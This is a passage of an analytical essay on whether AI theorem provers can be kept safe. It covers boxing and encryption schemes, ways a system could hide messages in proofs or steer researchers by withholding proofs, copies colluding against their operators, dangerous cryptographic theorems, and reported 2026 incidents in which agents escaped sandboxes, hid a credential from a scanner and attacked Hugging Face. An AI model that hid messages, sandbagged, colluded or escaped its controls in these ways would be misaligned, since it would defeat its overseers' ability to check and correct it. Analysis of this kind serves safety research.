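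The chamber and the simulations are meant to ensure that only the bit gets out. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, also from 2010, Christiano suggested doing this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program while the program and its data stay encrypted. The operators would run both the AI and the checker in encrypted form. Any other detectable effect of the AI's encrypted run would let someone distinguish it from the encrypted run of a harmless program, which would break the encryption. The guarantee therefore depends on the encryption being unbreakable in practice and on keeping the secret key away from the AI.

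The main obstacle is the extra computation. *FHE can't save us*, a reply to such proposals, estimates that encrypted computing takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much work as ordinary computing. Under encryption, con-leche's three-minute check of the original Riemann proof would take between about two days and six years, and the AI's search for the proof would be slower by the same factor.

### Counting the choices in a proof

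If a system can choose among M outputs that would all pass the check, its choice can carry log₂ M bits of information. A choice between two outputs can carry one bit, and a choice among 1,024 can carry ten.

Suppose a proof uses ten lemmas that don't depend on each other. The author can put them in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and the kernel accepts every one. The order can carry about 21.8 bits, enough to spell any four-letter word in a code agreed beforehand. A hundred such lemmas can carry about 525 bits, or more than 110 letters.

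Real lemmas often depend on each other, which reduces the number of possible orders, but names can carry more information than this removes. A name of eight lower-case letters carries up to 37.6 bits. If whoever wrote the original Riemann proof could choose between two names for each of a million declarations, the names could hold 125 kilobytes, about as much text as a 20,000-word essay. Comments can hold any amount of information, but they appear only in the source code, not in the export.

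The author also chooses the method. If four different arguments would work at each of fifty steps, the choices among them carry another 100 bits. These bits are harder to remove than those in names or order, because the choice of argument is part of the mathematics.

These figures are upper limits on the length of a message that would fit in a proof, and most proofs contain no message at all. The order of the lemmas might reflect only a human author's habit or a machine's random choice. But operators who distrust a system cannot tell a random order from a code they don't know.

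The freedom grows as people ask for more than a single bit:

| What people receive | What the system can choose | Room for a message |
|---|---|---|
| One bit about a theorem that people chose | Whether to submit a proof it has found | At most 1 bit per theorem, if the timing is fixed |
| The full proof | Also the method, lemmas, order and names | Hundreds of bits in a short proof, perhaps millions in a very long one |
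| The proof with an explanation | Also the wording, the emphasis and claims that no program has checked | About 3,000 bits more per page |
| Theorems that the system chose | Also the subject and any new definitions | About 78 bits more for choosing 10 theorems from 1,000, and no fixed limit if it can invent new ones |

The figure for explanations assumes that English carries roughly one bit per letter. The names in a long proof can hold more information than an explanation, so explanations are dangerous mainly because people read them and tend to believe them, not because of their length.

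In the comments under *Cryptographic Boxes*, one person imagined having a boxed AI write a textbook on how to build safe AI, with exercises, so that researchers would understand every step themselves, and added sarcastically that people are hard to fool. Another doubted that words and diagrams on a page could quickly and reliably take control of any reader. A third answered that the book would need only one gap in its reasoning, hidden behind the best hand-waving ever written. The third comment seems right, since an explanation can do harm just by sending its readers in the wrong direction. People can use a formal proof to check what an explanation claims about the individual steps, but not what it claims about why the theorem matters or what to study next.

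### Removing the choices

A canonical form is a set of rules that turns different versions of a proof into the same file. A short trusted program could delete comments, replace names with numbers, remove unused lemmas, and sort the remaining ones by content. The hundred independent lemmas would then always appear in the same order, so their order could no longer carry 525 bits. The proof would be just as valid, and the checkers could run on the cleaned file.

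The rules would remove the names and comments that help people read the proof. They also would not restrict the choice of method, so a system could still send a message through the arguments it uses.

A length limit makes it harder to hide a message in a proof, because a shorter proof has fewer steps to hide it in. The rewritten Riemann proof is far shorter than the original, but Claude worked on both versions, and a system that wanted to keep a message could carry it over into the shorter one. The rewriting therefore gives someone who distrusts Claude less reassurance than one might expect from the difference in length.

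The strictest rule would be to accept only the shortest valid proof and, if several are equally short, the one that comes first in alphabetical order. Only one file qualifies, so the system has no choice about what to submit. This rule is very hard to enforce. To confirm that no proof is shorter than one of n binary digits, a checker might have to try every shorter string, and there are almost 2ⁿ of them. Christiano doubted that even people who managed to prove the Riemann hypothesis could show that they had found its shortest proof.

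The scheme in his essay tries to get a proof close to this one without checking that it is the shortest. The operators send each request to a fresh copy of the AI, and the verifier reports only whether that copy supplied a suitable proof. They ask for a proof one binary digit long, then two digits, and so on. If the first success comes at three digits, they next ask for a three-digit proof that begins with 0. If that fails, the proof must begin with 1, so they ask for one that begins with 10. If that succeeds, they ask for 100, and if that fails, the proof is 101. The operators assemble the proof from these yes-or-no answers and never see a file that the AI wrote.

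This takes about two questions per digit, but Christiano also describes a version that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. The operators first find the proof's length by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 40 questions because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. They then add random conditions, each satisfied by about half of all proofs, and use about 40 more questions to find how many conditions leave just one proof. The last copy can then safely hand over the whole file, because only one file will pass.

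The scheme fails if the copies withhold proofs they could supply. Christiano proposed to reward each copy that supplied a proof and destroy each one that didn't. But jsteinhardt pointed out that all the copies might follow the same rule, such as "fail unless the proof contains this message". The operators would then reconstruct the first proof that contained the message. Yudkowsky added that the copies would not need to communicate, because each could predict what the others would do in the same position.

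Christiano replied that no copy would gain anything by sacrificing itself for the rest. Jimrandomh agreed that this followed from the assumptions but thought a real AI was unlikely to satisfy them, since it might, for example, expect to take over the world and undo its punishment. In 2013 Wei Dai suggested that the copies might commit to cooperating before any of them knew which would have to sacrifice itself. Christiano answered that he had learned much since writing the essay and that the scheme did not work. The dispute is about the AI's goals, which the safety argument was supposed to make irrelevant.

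A simpler option is to discard the proof and keep only the verdict. People then lose the mathematical ideas in the proof, which are often worth more than knowing that the theorem is true. They also lose the chance to check it again. Suppose operators had run the official kernel and nanoda on a proof in June 2026 and then deleted the file. When the Collatz "disproof" got past both checkers a month later, they would have had no way to find out whether their theorem was affected. A compromise would be to keep the file sealed and open it only to new checking programs.

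### What "no proof found" means

An output of 1 from the verifier certifies that the statement has a proof, but an output of 0 means only that the verifier accepted no proof. The statement may be false, or true but impossible to prove from the axioms. It may be provable but too hard for the system, or the system may have found a proof and withheld it. The checker may also have declined a valid proof, as con-leche sometimes does.

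In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson gives an explicit example of a statement that is almost certainly true but unprovable. He and Adam Yedidia listed the rules of a Turing machine, a very simple abstract computer, with 7,918 internal states. The machine runs forever if a stronger theory of sets is consistent, but the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove that it does. If people asked for a proof from those axioms that the machine runs forever, the verifier would have to output 0, however capable and honest the AI was.

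Operators might want a system whose 0 always means "unprovable". *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* explains why no program can provide this, using Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If a computer program eventually stops, Peano arithmetic can prove this by going through the program's steps. So if the system answered 0 when asked whether Peano arithmetic proves that a program stops, that program would have to run forever. The system could therefore decide, for every program, whether it stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this.

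The operators can reduce the ambiguity by asking separately for a proof of the statement and a proof of its negation. A 1 for either settles the question, which stays open only if both requests return 0.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a 2022 essay, suggests using interactive proofs for questions with a limited range, such as whether there is a valid proof under a million digits. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover and keeps its own random choices secret. In a standard example, the prover claims that no relabelling of the points in one network of points and lines turns it into another. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which it was. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If the claim is false, the shuffled network could have come from either one, so the prover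 can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

A more complicated version of this method works for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an enormous amount of time. That includes confirming that no valid proof is shorter than a given length. Each "no" in Christiano's scheme could then come with evidence, and the copies could no longer give false answers about which proof comes first. But *Pivotal acts* leaves open how much extra work this would require of the prover, and a system can still refuse to take part.

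### Sending a message by withholding proofs

Suppose people give a system N theorems, all of which it can prove. It can submit or withhold each proof separately, so it can produce any of 2ᴺ patterns of 1s (proved) and 0s (not proved). The pattern can carry up to N bits, even though every 1 is correct and nobody has seen a proof. Twenty theorems allow 1,048,576 patterns, enough to spell any four-letter word. If the system can prove only some of the theorems, the pattern can carry at most one bit for each theorem it can prove, because the system has no choice about the rest.

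A system could send a message through its choice of which theorems to prove and which to leave unproved. Using every possible pattern would make the system look weak, because in most patterns it fails to prove about half the theorems. If it withholds at most 5 proofs out of 100, about 79 million patterns are possible, which can carry only about 26 bits. A high success rate therefore limits how much information a system can send this way. Operators can calculate the limit from the number of failures, without knowing which were deliberate.

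*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the same problem in a "low-bandwidth oracle", an AI that can only choose an answer from a list its operators consider safe. One way to make the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Suppose 5 bits are safe but the question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. Asking two oracles for half the answer each may not be safe, because the halves can combine into a dangerous message and the oracles may cooperate to produce one.

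One proposed safeguard is to divide a question into small parts and verify the answer to each part before asking about the next. This only partly works for a list of theorems, because a computer can check each proof the system returns but can't check a report that it found no proof. A system that reports failure on a hundred theorems may be telling the truth each time, but no checker can confirm it.

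Coded words are probably the lesser worry, because the system can steer its operators without any code. If mathematicians have two possible approaches to a problem and ask for the first lemma of each, the system could prove both but submit only one proof. The mathematicians would then follow the approach that seems to work, and the system would have decided the direction of their research by withholding a single proof. *Pivotal acts* calls this kind of strategic refusal a "potentially fatal obstacle" to the whole idea.

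It suggests two defences. The operators can decide in advance which questions they will ask after each possible answer, so that they don't improvise after a failure. This works only if they stick to the plan when the results are disappointing. They can also run different AI systems on problems of varying difficulty and stop using any system that seems to be holding back. To do that, they need to know how hard each problem is, and they usually don't know this for unsolved problems. Including some theorems that people have already proved but the system has not seen would help. If the system fails on one of these but succeeds on harder ones, the operators have reason to suspect it is holding back.

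They could also combine all hundred theorems into one and accept only a proof of the whole. This reduces the output from a hundred bits to one, but if a single theorem is beyond the system's ability, the other ninety-nine are lost too.

Showing people only the verdict and hiding the proof removes most of the danger, because a full proof gives the system far more room to convey other information. A reader's comment on Arbital, the website that published Yudkowsky's dialogue, argues that hiding the proof makes little difference. Its reasons are that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can cause trouble either way, and that if the AI always does its best, people can recover the full answer with yes-or-no questions. The comment is right that withholding answers defeats both designs.

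### True statements chosen to mislead

An AI can mislead people with correct theorems, a risk not covered by Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that it cannot fake safety by proving an incorrect one. Suppose people are choosing between two algorithms for the same task. The system proves that the first is faster on five common kinds of input. It has also found that the first is disastrously slow on a sixth kind, but it leaves this out. Every proof is valid, but a reader who takes the list for a fair survey will probably choose the wrong algorithm.

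People can protect themselves here by writing the theorem they need, such as "the first algorithm is faster on every input". The system cannot prove this, so the verifier outputs 0. If people choose the statements, a system can mislead them only by withholding proofs, but a system that chooses the statements also controls the subject, and readers may not notice what it leaves out.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice asks whether the AI could suggest theorems as well as prove them, including theorems about how to design other AI systems. Bob objects that this would restore a rich output channel. The AI could propose a framework, prove something true about it and hide a trap in the part the theorem does not cover. New definitions would make such a trap easier to hide.

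*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a further problem with oracles that make predictions. An oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answer may choose the wording that makes its prediction come true. To illustrate how predictions can affect what they predict, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the public saw the forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6.

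A theorem is true whether or not anyone reads it, whereas a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking oracles questions whose answers do not depend on people knowing them, and mathematical questions meet this condition. This advantage applies only to the truth of each theorem, because what people do after reading a theorem still depends on which one they read.

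Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, is meant to remove the incentive to influence readers. Occasionally, at random, the operators hide the answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it. The oracle is rewarded only for these hidden answers, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. In the experiment, the network learned only from the hidden forecasts, and its error on them fell to zero.

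This design would suit a theorem prover well, because a proof checker can score a hidden proof immediately, whereas a forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known. But it works only if the system pursues only its own reward. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, an online discussion of Armstrong's work, objected that separate oracles might give answers that improve each other's chances of release, even without any contact. The design therefore depends on the system's aims, as Christiano's does, while a canonical form or a one-bit output limits what the system can send regardless of its aims.

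### Whether a system that knows nothing of people could do this

A system has to know something about its readers to manipulate them. A mathematics-only system is supposed to know only mathematics, so its choices should be no more persuasive than random ones. This protection depends on how little the system can work out about its readers for itself.

Bob's view that an AI could deduce a lot from its own code has had some support. In the comments on Christiano's essay, cousin_it suggested that an AI that considered every possible world, and weighed each by its simplicity, could probably work out from its programming that humans walk on two legs. An anonymous commenter replied that this method cannot run on any real computer, and that an AI might need infinite time and memory to learn such things from its code. The reply is convincing for facts as specific as how many legs humans walk on, but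 less reassuring about simpler conclusions, such as that someone built the system, chooses its questions and reads its answers.

In practice, a system would have more than its own code to learn from. Mathlib is full of English words and mathematicians' names, and its definition of the Riemann hypothesis is called `RiemannHypothesis`. The theorems people request also reveal what interests them. To keep the system ignorant, operators would have to clean its input as carefully as its output, at least by replacing the names with numbers.

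The systems that proved the famous theorems of 2026, Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, learned a great deal about how people think from enormous amounts of human writing. They can be made to output only mathematics, but they are not mathematics-only systems in the full sense. Operators cannot count on these models lacking knowledge of people, so they have to rely on limiting the output.

A system that really had learned only mathematics seems unlikely to manipulate people deliberately, but its proofs could still influence readers in two other ways. First, if its developers reward proofs that people find convincing, training could make its proofs more persuasive than they deserve to be, even if the system doesn't know that people exist. Second, its proofs could influence other AI systems. To leave a message for a later copy of itself, the system needs no knowledge of people, only a reader that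 makes choices in the same way. AI systems already build on libraries that other AI systems wrote, such as Tau Ceti, so they may read proofs that no person ever reads. Operators who pass one system's proofs to the next can put them into canonical form first. This loses little, because the next system doesn't need the helpful names that canonical form removes.

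## When a true theorem is dangerous to know

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that a true theorem does no harm. But a proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid, and a valid proof makes a harmful result more dependable. Suppose a criminal hears of a new way to break a cipher. Without a machine-checked proof that it works, the criminal has to spend time and money testing a method that may well be worthless.

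Proof checking helps attackers most when an attack can't be tested simply by running it. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that a complete attack is very easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. A result that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster is harder to test, and a Lean proof can help there.

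### Methods, existence proofs and lost assurances

How much harm a theorem can do depends largely on whether its proof gives readers something they can use.

Some proofs contain a method. For example, if an odd number N is the product of p and q, it also equals a² − b², where a is the average of p and q, and b is half the difference between them. The proof shows how to factor N by trying values of a, starting just above the square root of N, until a² − N is a perfect square. For 8,051, the first value is 90, and 90² − 8,051 = 49 = 7², so 8,051 = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on large numbers being hard to factor, and this method breaks any RSA key whose two primes are too close together. A more recent example is SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. According to PostQuantum, a mathematical attack defeated it at full strength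 in 2022 by exploiting extra data that its users exchanged.

Other proofs show that something exists without giving an example. Many security systems use a function that turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint, and an attacker who had two files with the same fingerprint might be able to pass one off as the other. There are 2²⁵⁷ files of 257 bits but only 2²⁵⁶ fingerprints, so at least two of the files must share one. A short program that prints such a pair must also exist, but the proof doesn't help anyone write it. Cryptographers have always known this and still use the functions.

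In the P versus NP problem, too, an algorithm could exist without being useful. The problem asks whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the answer could be yes with an algorithm too slow ever to use.

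Finally, a theorem may remove the reason for believing something is secure without showing how to break it. Suppose a designer proves that anyone who could break a cipher quickly could also solve a particular puzzle quickly. People trust the cipher because nobody knows a quick way to solve the puzzle. If someone then finds one, the designer's theorem is still true and the cipher may be as hard to break as ever, but people have lost their reason for thinking so.

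Much of the trust in encryption rests on people having failed to find a fast way to break it. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) argues that public-key encryption, which protects web browsing and private messages, depends on shaky mathematical assumptions. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch says a problem is often believed to be hard because many people have tried and failed to find a fast method for it. He considers this worth noting but does not count it as mathematical evidence. Such failures count for even less now that AI systems solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

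### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems disproved an assumption of this kind. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above 0. If c were 1/3, every three extra variables would double the minimum number of steps.

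Fortnow describes the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent of OpenAI's algorithm grows like n·log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic published its own algorithm in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on 16 October with no human input, producing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). Both companies formalised their results in Lean.

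Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. For example, to find k people in a social network who all know one another, a program can try every group of k. If the hypothesis had been true, no algorithm could have done much better when k is large. That argument no longer holds, but Fortnow stresses that its conclusion may still be true.

The refutation has no practical effect on computation. If the constant factor in OpenAI's exponent were 1, the exponent for a million variables would be about 0.97n, barely below the n for trying every combination. Using the settings in OpenAI's paper, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of the actual algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store a formula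 on which the algorithm saves time.

The algorithm also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a list of cities), because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicted that no version of the algorithm would ever beat CDCL, a search method people already use on such formulas. RSA never depended on the hypothesis, since mathematicians have long known how to factor numbers in less than exponential time. Although the proof contains an explicit algorithm, its only effect so far has been on what researchers have reason to believe.

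### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings. Before publishing the statement, they told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose.

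They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and urged people to move to the US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics that cryptographers chose to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have a practical attack or one that is still too slow to use. The secrecy and the hurried move suggest that the companies consider the findings more than theoretical. If someone wrote a formal proof that one of these methods works, a sound checker would accept it. A mathematics-only system could output that proof while obeying all its restrictions, so the fourth premise is false as a general claim.

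News of the flaws alone had effects. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reported that three US agencies found no immediate and widespread threat on 2 December, but that one of them, the National Security Agency, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" the same day. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

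### Choosing the questions in advance

The simplest control is for people to choose the theorems and avoid subjects such as cryptography. They then lose whatever the system might have discovered there, including weaknesses that defenders need to know about.

People also cannot always foresee how someone will use a theorem. The attack on SIKE relied on a result about curves that Ernst Kani published in 1997, more than a decade before anyone designed a scheme of that type. A careful screener in 1997 would have had no reason to refuse a question that led to it. A harmless question can also have a proof that contains a dangerous method in an intermediate step, so operators who rely on screening questions must read the proof too or withhold it.

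### Reviewing results before release

Reviewers see the result itself, so they can judge it better than someone who sees only the question. Anthropic has had to decide several times whether to publish a result. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The company told HAWK's designers in June and published in July, when no production system was affected. On 30 November it published results on lattices, the mathematics behind many post-quantum schemes. Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026) judged that the new attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size to threaten today's systems. Ben-Sasson (*Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, 2026) also saw no immediate threat but warned against dismissing the work. The findings that Anthropic withheld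 in December concern cryptography already in use, which is a sensible criterion for withholding results.

TIME (2026) reported that Oratomic, a quantum-computing team outside the AI companies, briefed US officials before publishing a result it had reached with the help of AI.

This kind of review takes time and needs people who understand both the proof and the systems it might affect. *Open No More* (2026), another of Fortnow's posts, reports that the 722 papers OpenAI released in October solved 372 open problems. Few specialists could check that many papers for harmful uses, and none could review a proof of 17 million lines.

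Withholding a result also gives power to the people who know it. The Rupture Brief warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Everyone else has to act on their word. That was tolerable in December because replacement standards already existed, so the companies could recommend a remedy without describing the problem. Doing so would be much harder in a field with no replacement ready.

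Secrecy may not last long. OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis ten days after Anthropic's model had found one, so if Anthropic had kept its result secret, the refutation would have stayed secret for only those ten days.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that one of two balls is red and the other green, without telling him which is which. Ben puts the balls behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna then says whether he swapped them. As with the shuffled networks in an interactive proof, she is very unlikely to keep answering correctly unless the balls differ in colour. After enough rounds Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

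Google's researchers used a far more elaborate version in March 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* estimates how large a quantum computer would have to be to break a common type of digital signature. The researchers withheld the circuit, the sequence of basic operations that the attack requires. Instead, they wrote a program that tests a secret circuit on nine thousand random inputs, and published a zero-knowledge proof that their circuit had passed. A reader can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

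The proof covers less than the headline claim. It shows that the researchers have a circuit of a stated size that, on most inputs, correctly adds points on a particular curve, which is one step of the attack. The researchers explain why this is enough to support their estimate, but readers have to judge that explanation themselves.

Operators of a mathematics-only system could in principle run a Lean checker on a secret proof and publish a zero-knowledge proof that the checker accepted it. This would take much more computing power than an ordinary check and would add the zero-knowledge software to the trusted base. Mathematicians would learn that the theorem is true but not why. Zero-knowledge proofs of this sort also depend on cryptographic assumptions, which is a problem if the secret result breaks one of them.

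### What a single bit tells an attacker

A perfect zero-knowledge proof still reveals that the result is true. That single bit is too short for a hostile system to hide a message in, but it answers the question people asked. If they asked whether a fast attack on a cipher exists, a yes is valuable to anyone trying to find one.

Suppose a criminal group believes there is a 1% chance that such an attack exists. A search would cost $1 million and would find the attack if it exists, and the attack would be worth $20 million. The expected payoff is $200,000, less than the search would cost, so the group does not search. Once someone credible announces that the attack exists, the expected payoff rises to $20 million.

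For this reason, Aaronson doubted in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that Google's secrecy would help much. He wrote that once other groups know a smaller circuit exists, they may soon find it too. A reader of his blog recalled that in 2017 someone announced an attack on a conventional system without giving the details, and that someone else worked them out within a week. Other researchers also posted simpler versions of the October refutation within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, described another a month later, but this is weaker evidence because they could all read the original proofs.

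Real announcements usually reveal more than one bit of information. Google published the size of its circuit. Anthropic and OpenAI ruled out the post-quantum standards, which narrows the search, and disclosed that AI models can find such weaknesses. Silence would have denied attackers these clues, but the government could hardly have urged everyone to hurry without giving a reason.

Google's decision reminded Aaronson of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a chain reaction needs and did not publish the figure. The security experts he most respected rejected the comparison and told him that their field had decades of experience with this question and that the answer was to publish.

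### The case for early discovery

Most theorems have no evident harmful use. Among the results in OpenAI's October release, Fortnow highlights a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, and a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers. Neither has an obvious use for an attacker. The release is a biased sample, though, because OpenAI chose its contents. Even so, the dangerous results known so far are mostly in cryptography, and a general ban on publishing AI mathematics would block a great deal of harmless work to stop very few dangerous results.

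Defenders can also gain from dangerous theorems. A mathematical weakness exists whether or not anyone has found it, and the joint statement argues that finding it early gives defenders time to act. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports caution about what researchers disclose but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries would continue theirs. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, since the world is already replacing its encryption standards.

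Fortnow goes further and hopes that P = NP, with an efficient algorithm. He regards the worry about cryptography as short-term thinking, because such an algorithm would help solve many hard problems, including curing diseases. Gasarch replied that encryption would be broken first, and he doubted that civilisation would get through that period in good shape.

The case for early discovery is convincing when defenders learn of a weakness first and have a replacement for the broken system, as in December. Even then, a replacement cannot protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded and can decrypt later. A mathematics-only system that automatically published every checked proof would give attackers the method at the same time as defenders. Attackers might need only days to use it, while even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need months to replace their own encryption.

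## What the proof does not show about the system that found it

The fifth premise of the safety argument is that the system affects the world only through its output. A certificate like the one for the Riemann hypothesis has no bearing on this premise, because it describes a file, and harm could happen before the file exists. That harm could come from how developers trained the system, the programs it ran during its search, the tools it used or the networks it could reach.

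### Two systems with the same proof

Suppose two AI systems are working on the same theorem. One only searches for a proof. The other also gets onto the internet and copies itself to a hospital's computers before returning to the proof. Both produce the same valid proof, so someone who has only the proof file can't tell which system wrote it.

A long record of valid proofs is only weak evidence that a system is harmless. Suppose operators think there is a 10% chance that their system is hostile. If a hostile system would submit an invalid proof 1% of the time and a harmless one never would, then 100 valid proofs in a row lower the chance to about 4%. But if a hostile system would submit only valid proofs, the chance stays at 10% however many it submits. A hostile system that needs people to keep using it has a good reason to submit only valid proofs.

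The search can be risky even when the system uses no tool except Lean. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a bet between two specialists on whether AI will fool Lean's users, points out that the code Lean runs while building a file can write to the disk. A system that tests its drafts in Lean therefore has access to a general-purpose programming language throughout its search. Operators could avoid this by having the system send finished proof objects straight to a kernel, but it would then have to work without tactics.

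### How Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem

The systems behind the results of 2026 had much more than Lean. The best-documented case is the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had known a proof since 1995, so the task was to write it in Lean and add whatever it needed that Mathlib lacked.

Anthropic used a general-purpose research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Dozens of copies worked in parallel as agents, each pursuing its task over many steps and able to use software tools. The first attempts failed after some early progress, when the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof, not counting automatically generated lines, comes from those attempts.

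The project succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, had designed with his group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a map of theorem statements that links each statement to the ones its proof relies on. An agent could check the map for what still needed proving and search plain-language descriptions of the theorems to avoid proving something twice.

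Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes an eleven-day run that began on 7 August. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and afterwards only commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, reviewed one another's statements and proved them. On the last day, one agent reviewed and approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. The final gap closed at 10 p.m. on 17 August, after about six billion tokens of output. The agents had proved some 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,511, and had written 13 million lines of Lean.

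Prove2Me checked each proof separately, assuming the statements that the proof relied on. This can miss a circular argument, in which the proofs of two theorems each assume the other theorem. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single project. This recheck had not yet been done when a colleague asked in the team's chat, on the night of the 17th, whether the whole theorem was now formalised, and a Claude agent decided that its reply had to say so.

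That was careful and honest behaviour. But Claude also chose most of the excerpts that Anthropic published from the run, so they are weak evidence of how the agents behaved over the eleven days. The recheck is no evidence of their behaviour, since it would have given the same result even if one of the agents had spent a night attacking another company.

### Why an argument about a narrow prover does not carry over

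A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for a mathematics-only system would rely on what the system lacks. For example, a system that had never learned what a computer network is could not plan an attack on one, but the Fermat agents had few such gaps.

| | Imagined mathematics-only system | Claude in the Fermat project |
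|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Mathematics only | General, including how to write software |
| Tools | A proof search | Lean, a programming-agent framework and an outside platform |
| Contact with other AI systems | None | Dozens of agents that shared and reviewed work |
| Contact with people | Through checked proofs | Through written updates and a team chat as well |

The argument that an AI is safe because it is isolated and knows little about the world does not apply to Claude, so the case for Claude's safety has to rest on other evidence, such as tests of its behaviour and limits on its access. None of this shows that Claude was dangerous.

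The same is true of other results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI stressed that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics.

Even a model built as a prover may know a lot about other subjects. Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, describe a model from the Chinese company Meituan that specialises in Lean. When they tested whether it had kept its more general abilities, it still scored 79% on a set of hard science questions and 82% on a programming test. The argument that a model is safe because it knows only mathematics therefore doesn't apply to this one.

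### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments or attacked real systems.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two incidents involving the model that had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In the first, staff gave it a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The challenge's instructions said to post them on GitHub, which the model's sandbox was supposed to block. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. On another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would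 not recognise it. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored it in a limited form after further training and with a new monitoring system.

The other OpenAI case was more serious. During cybersecurity tests in July, the company's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately used a shared software service to exchange messages about their discoveries and divide up the work. Many of them were trying to find the answers to their test questions.

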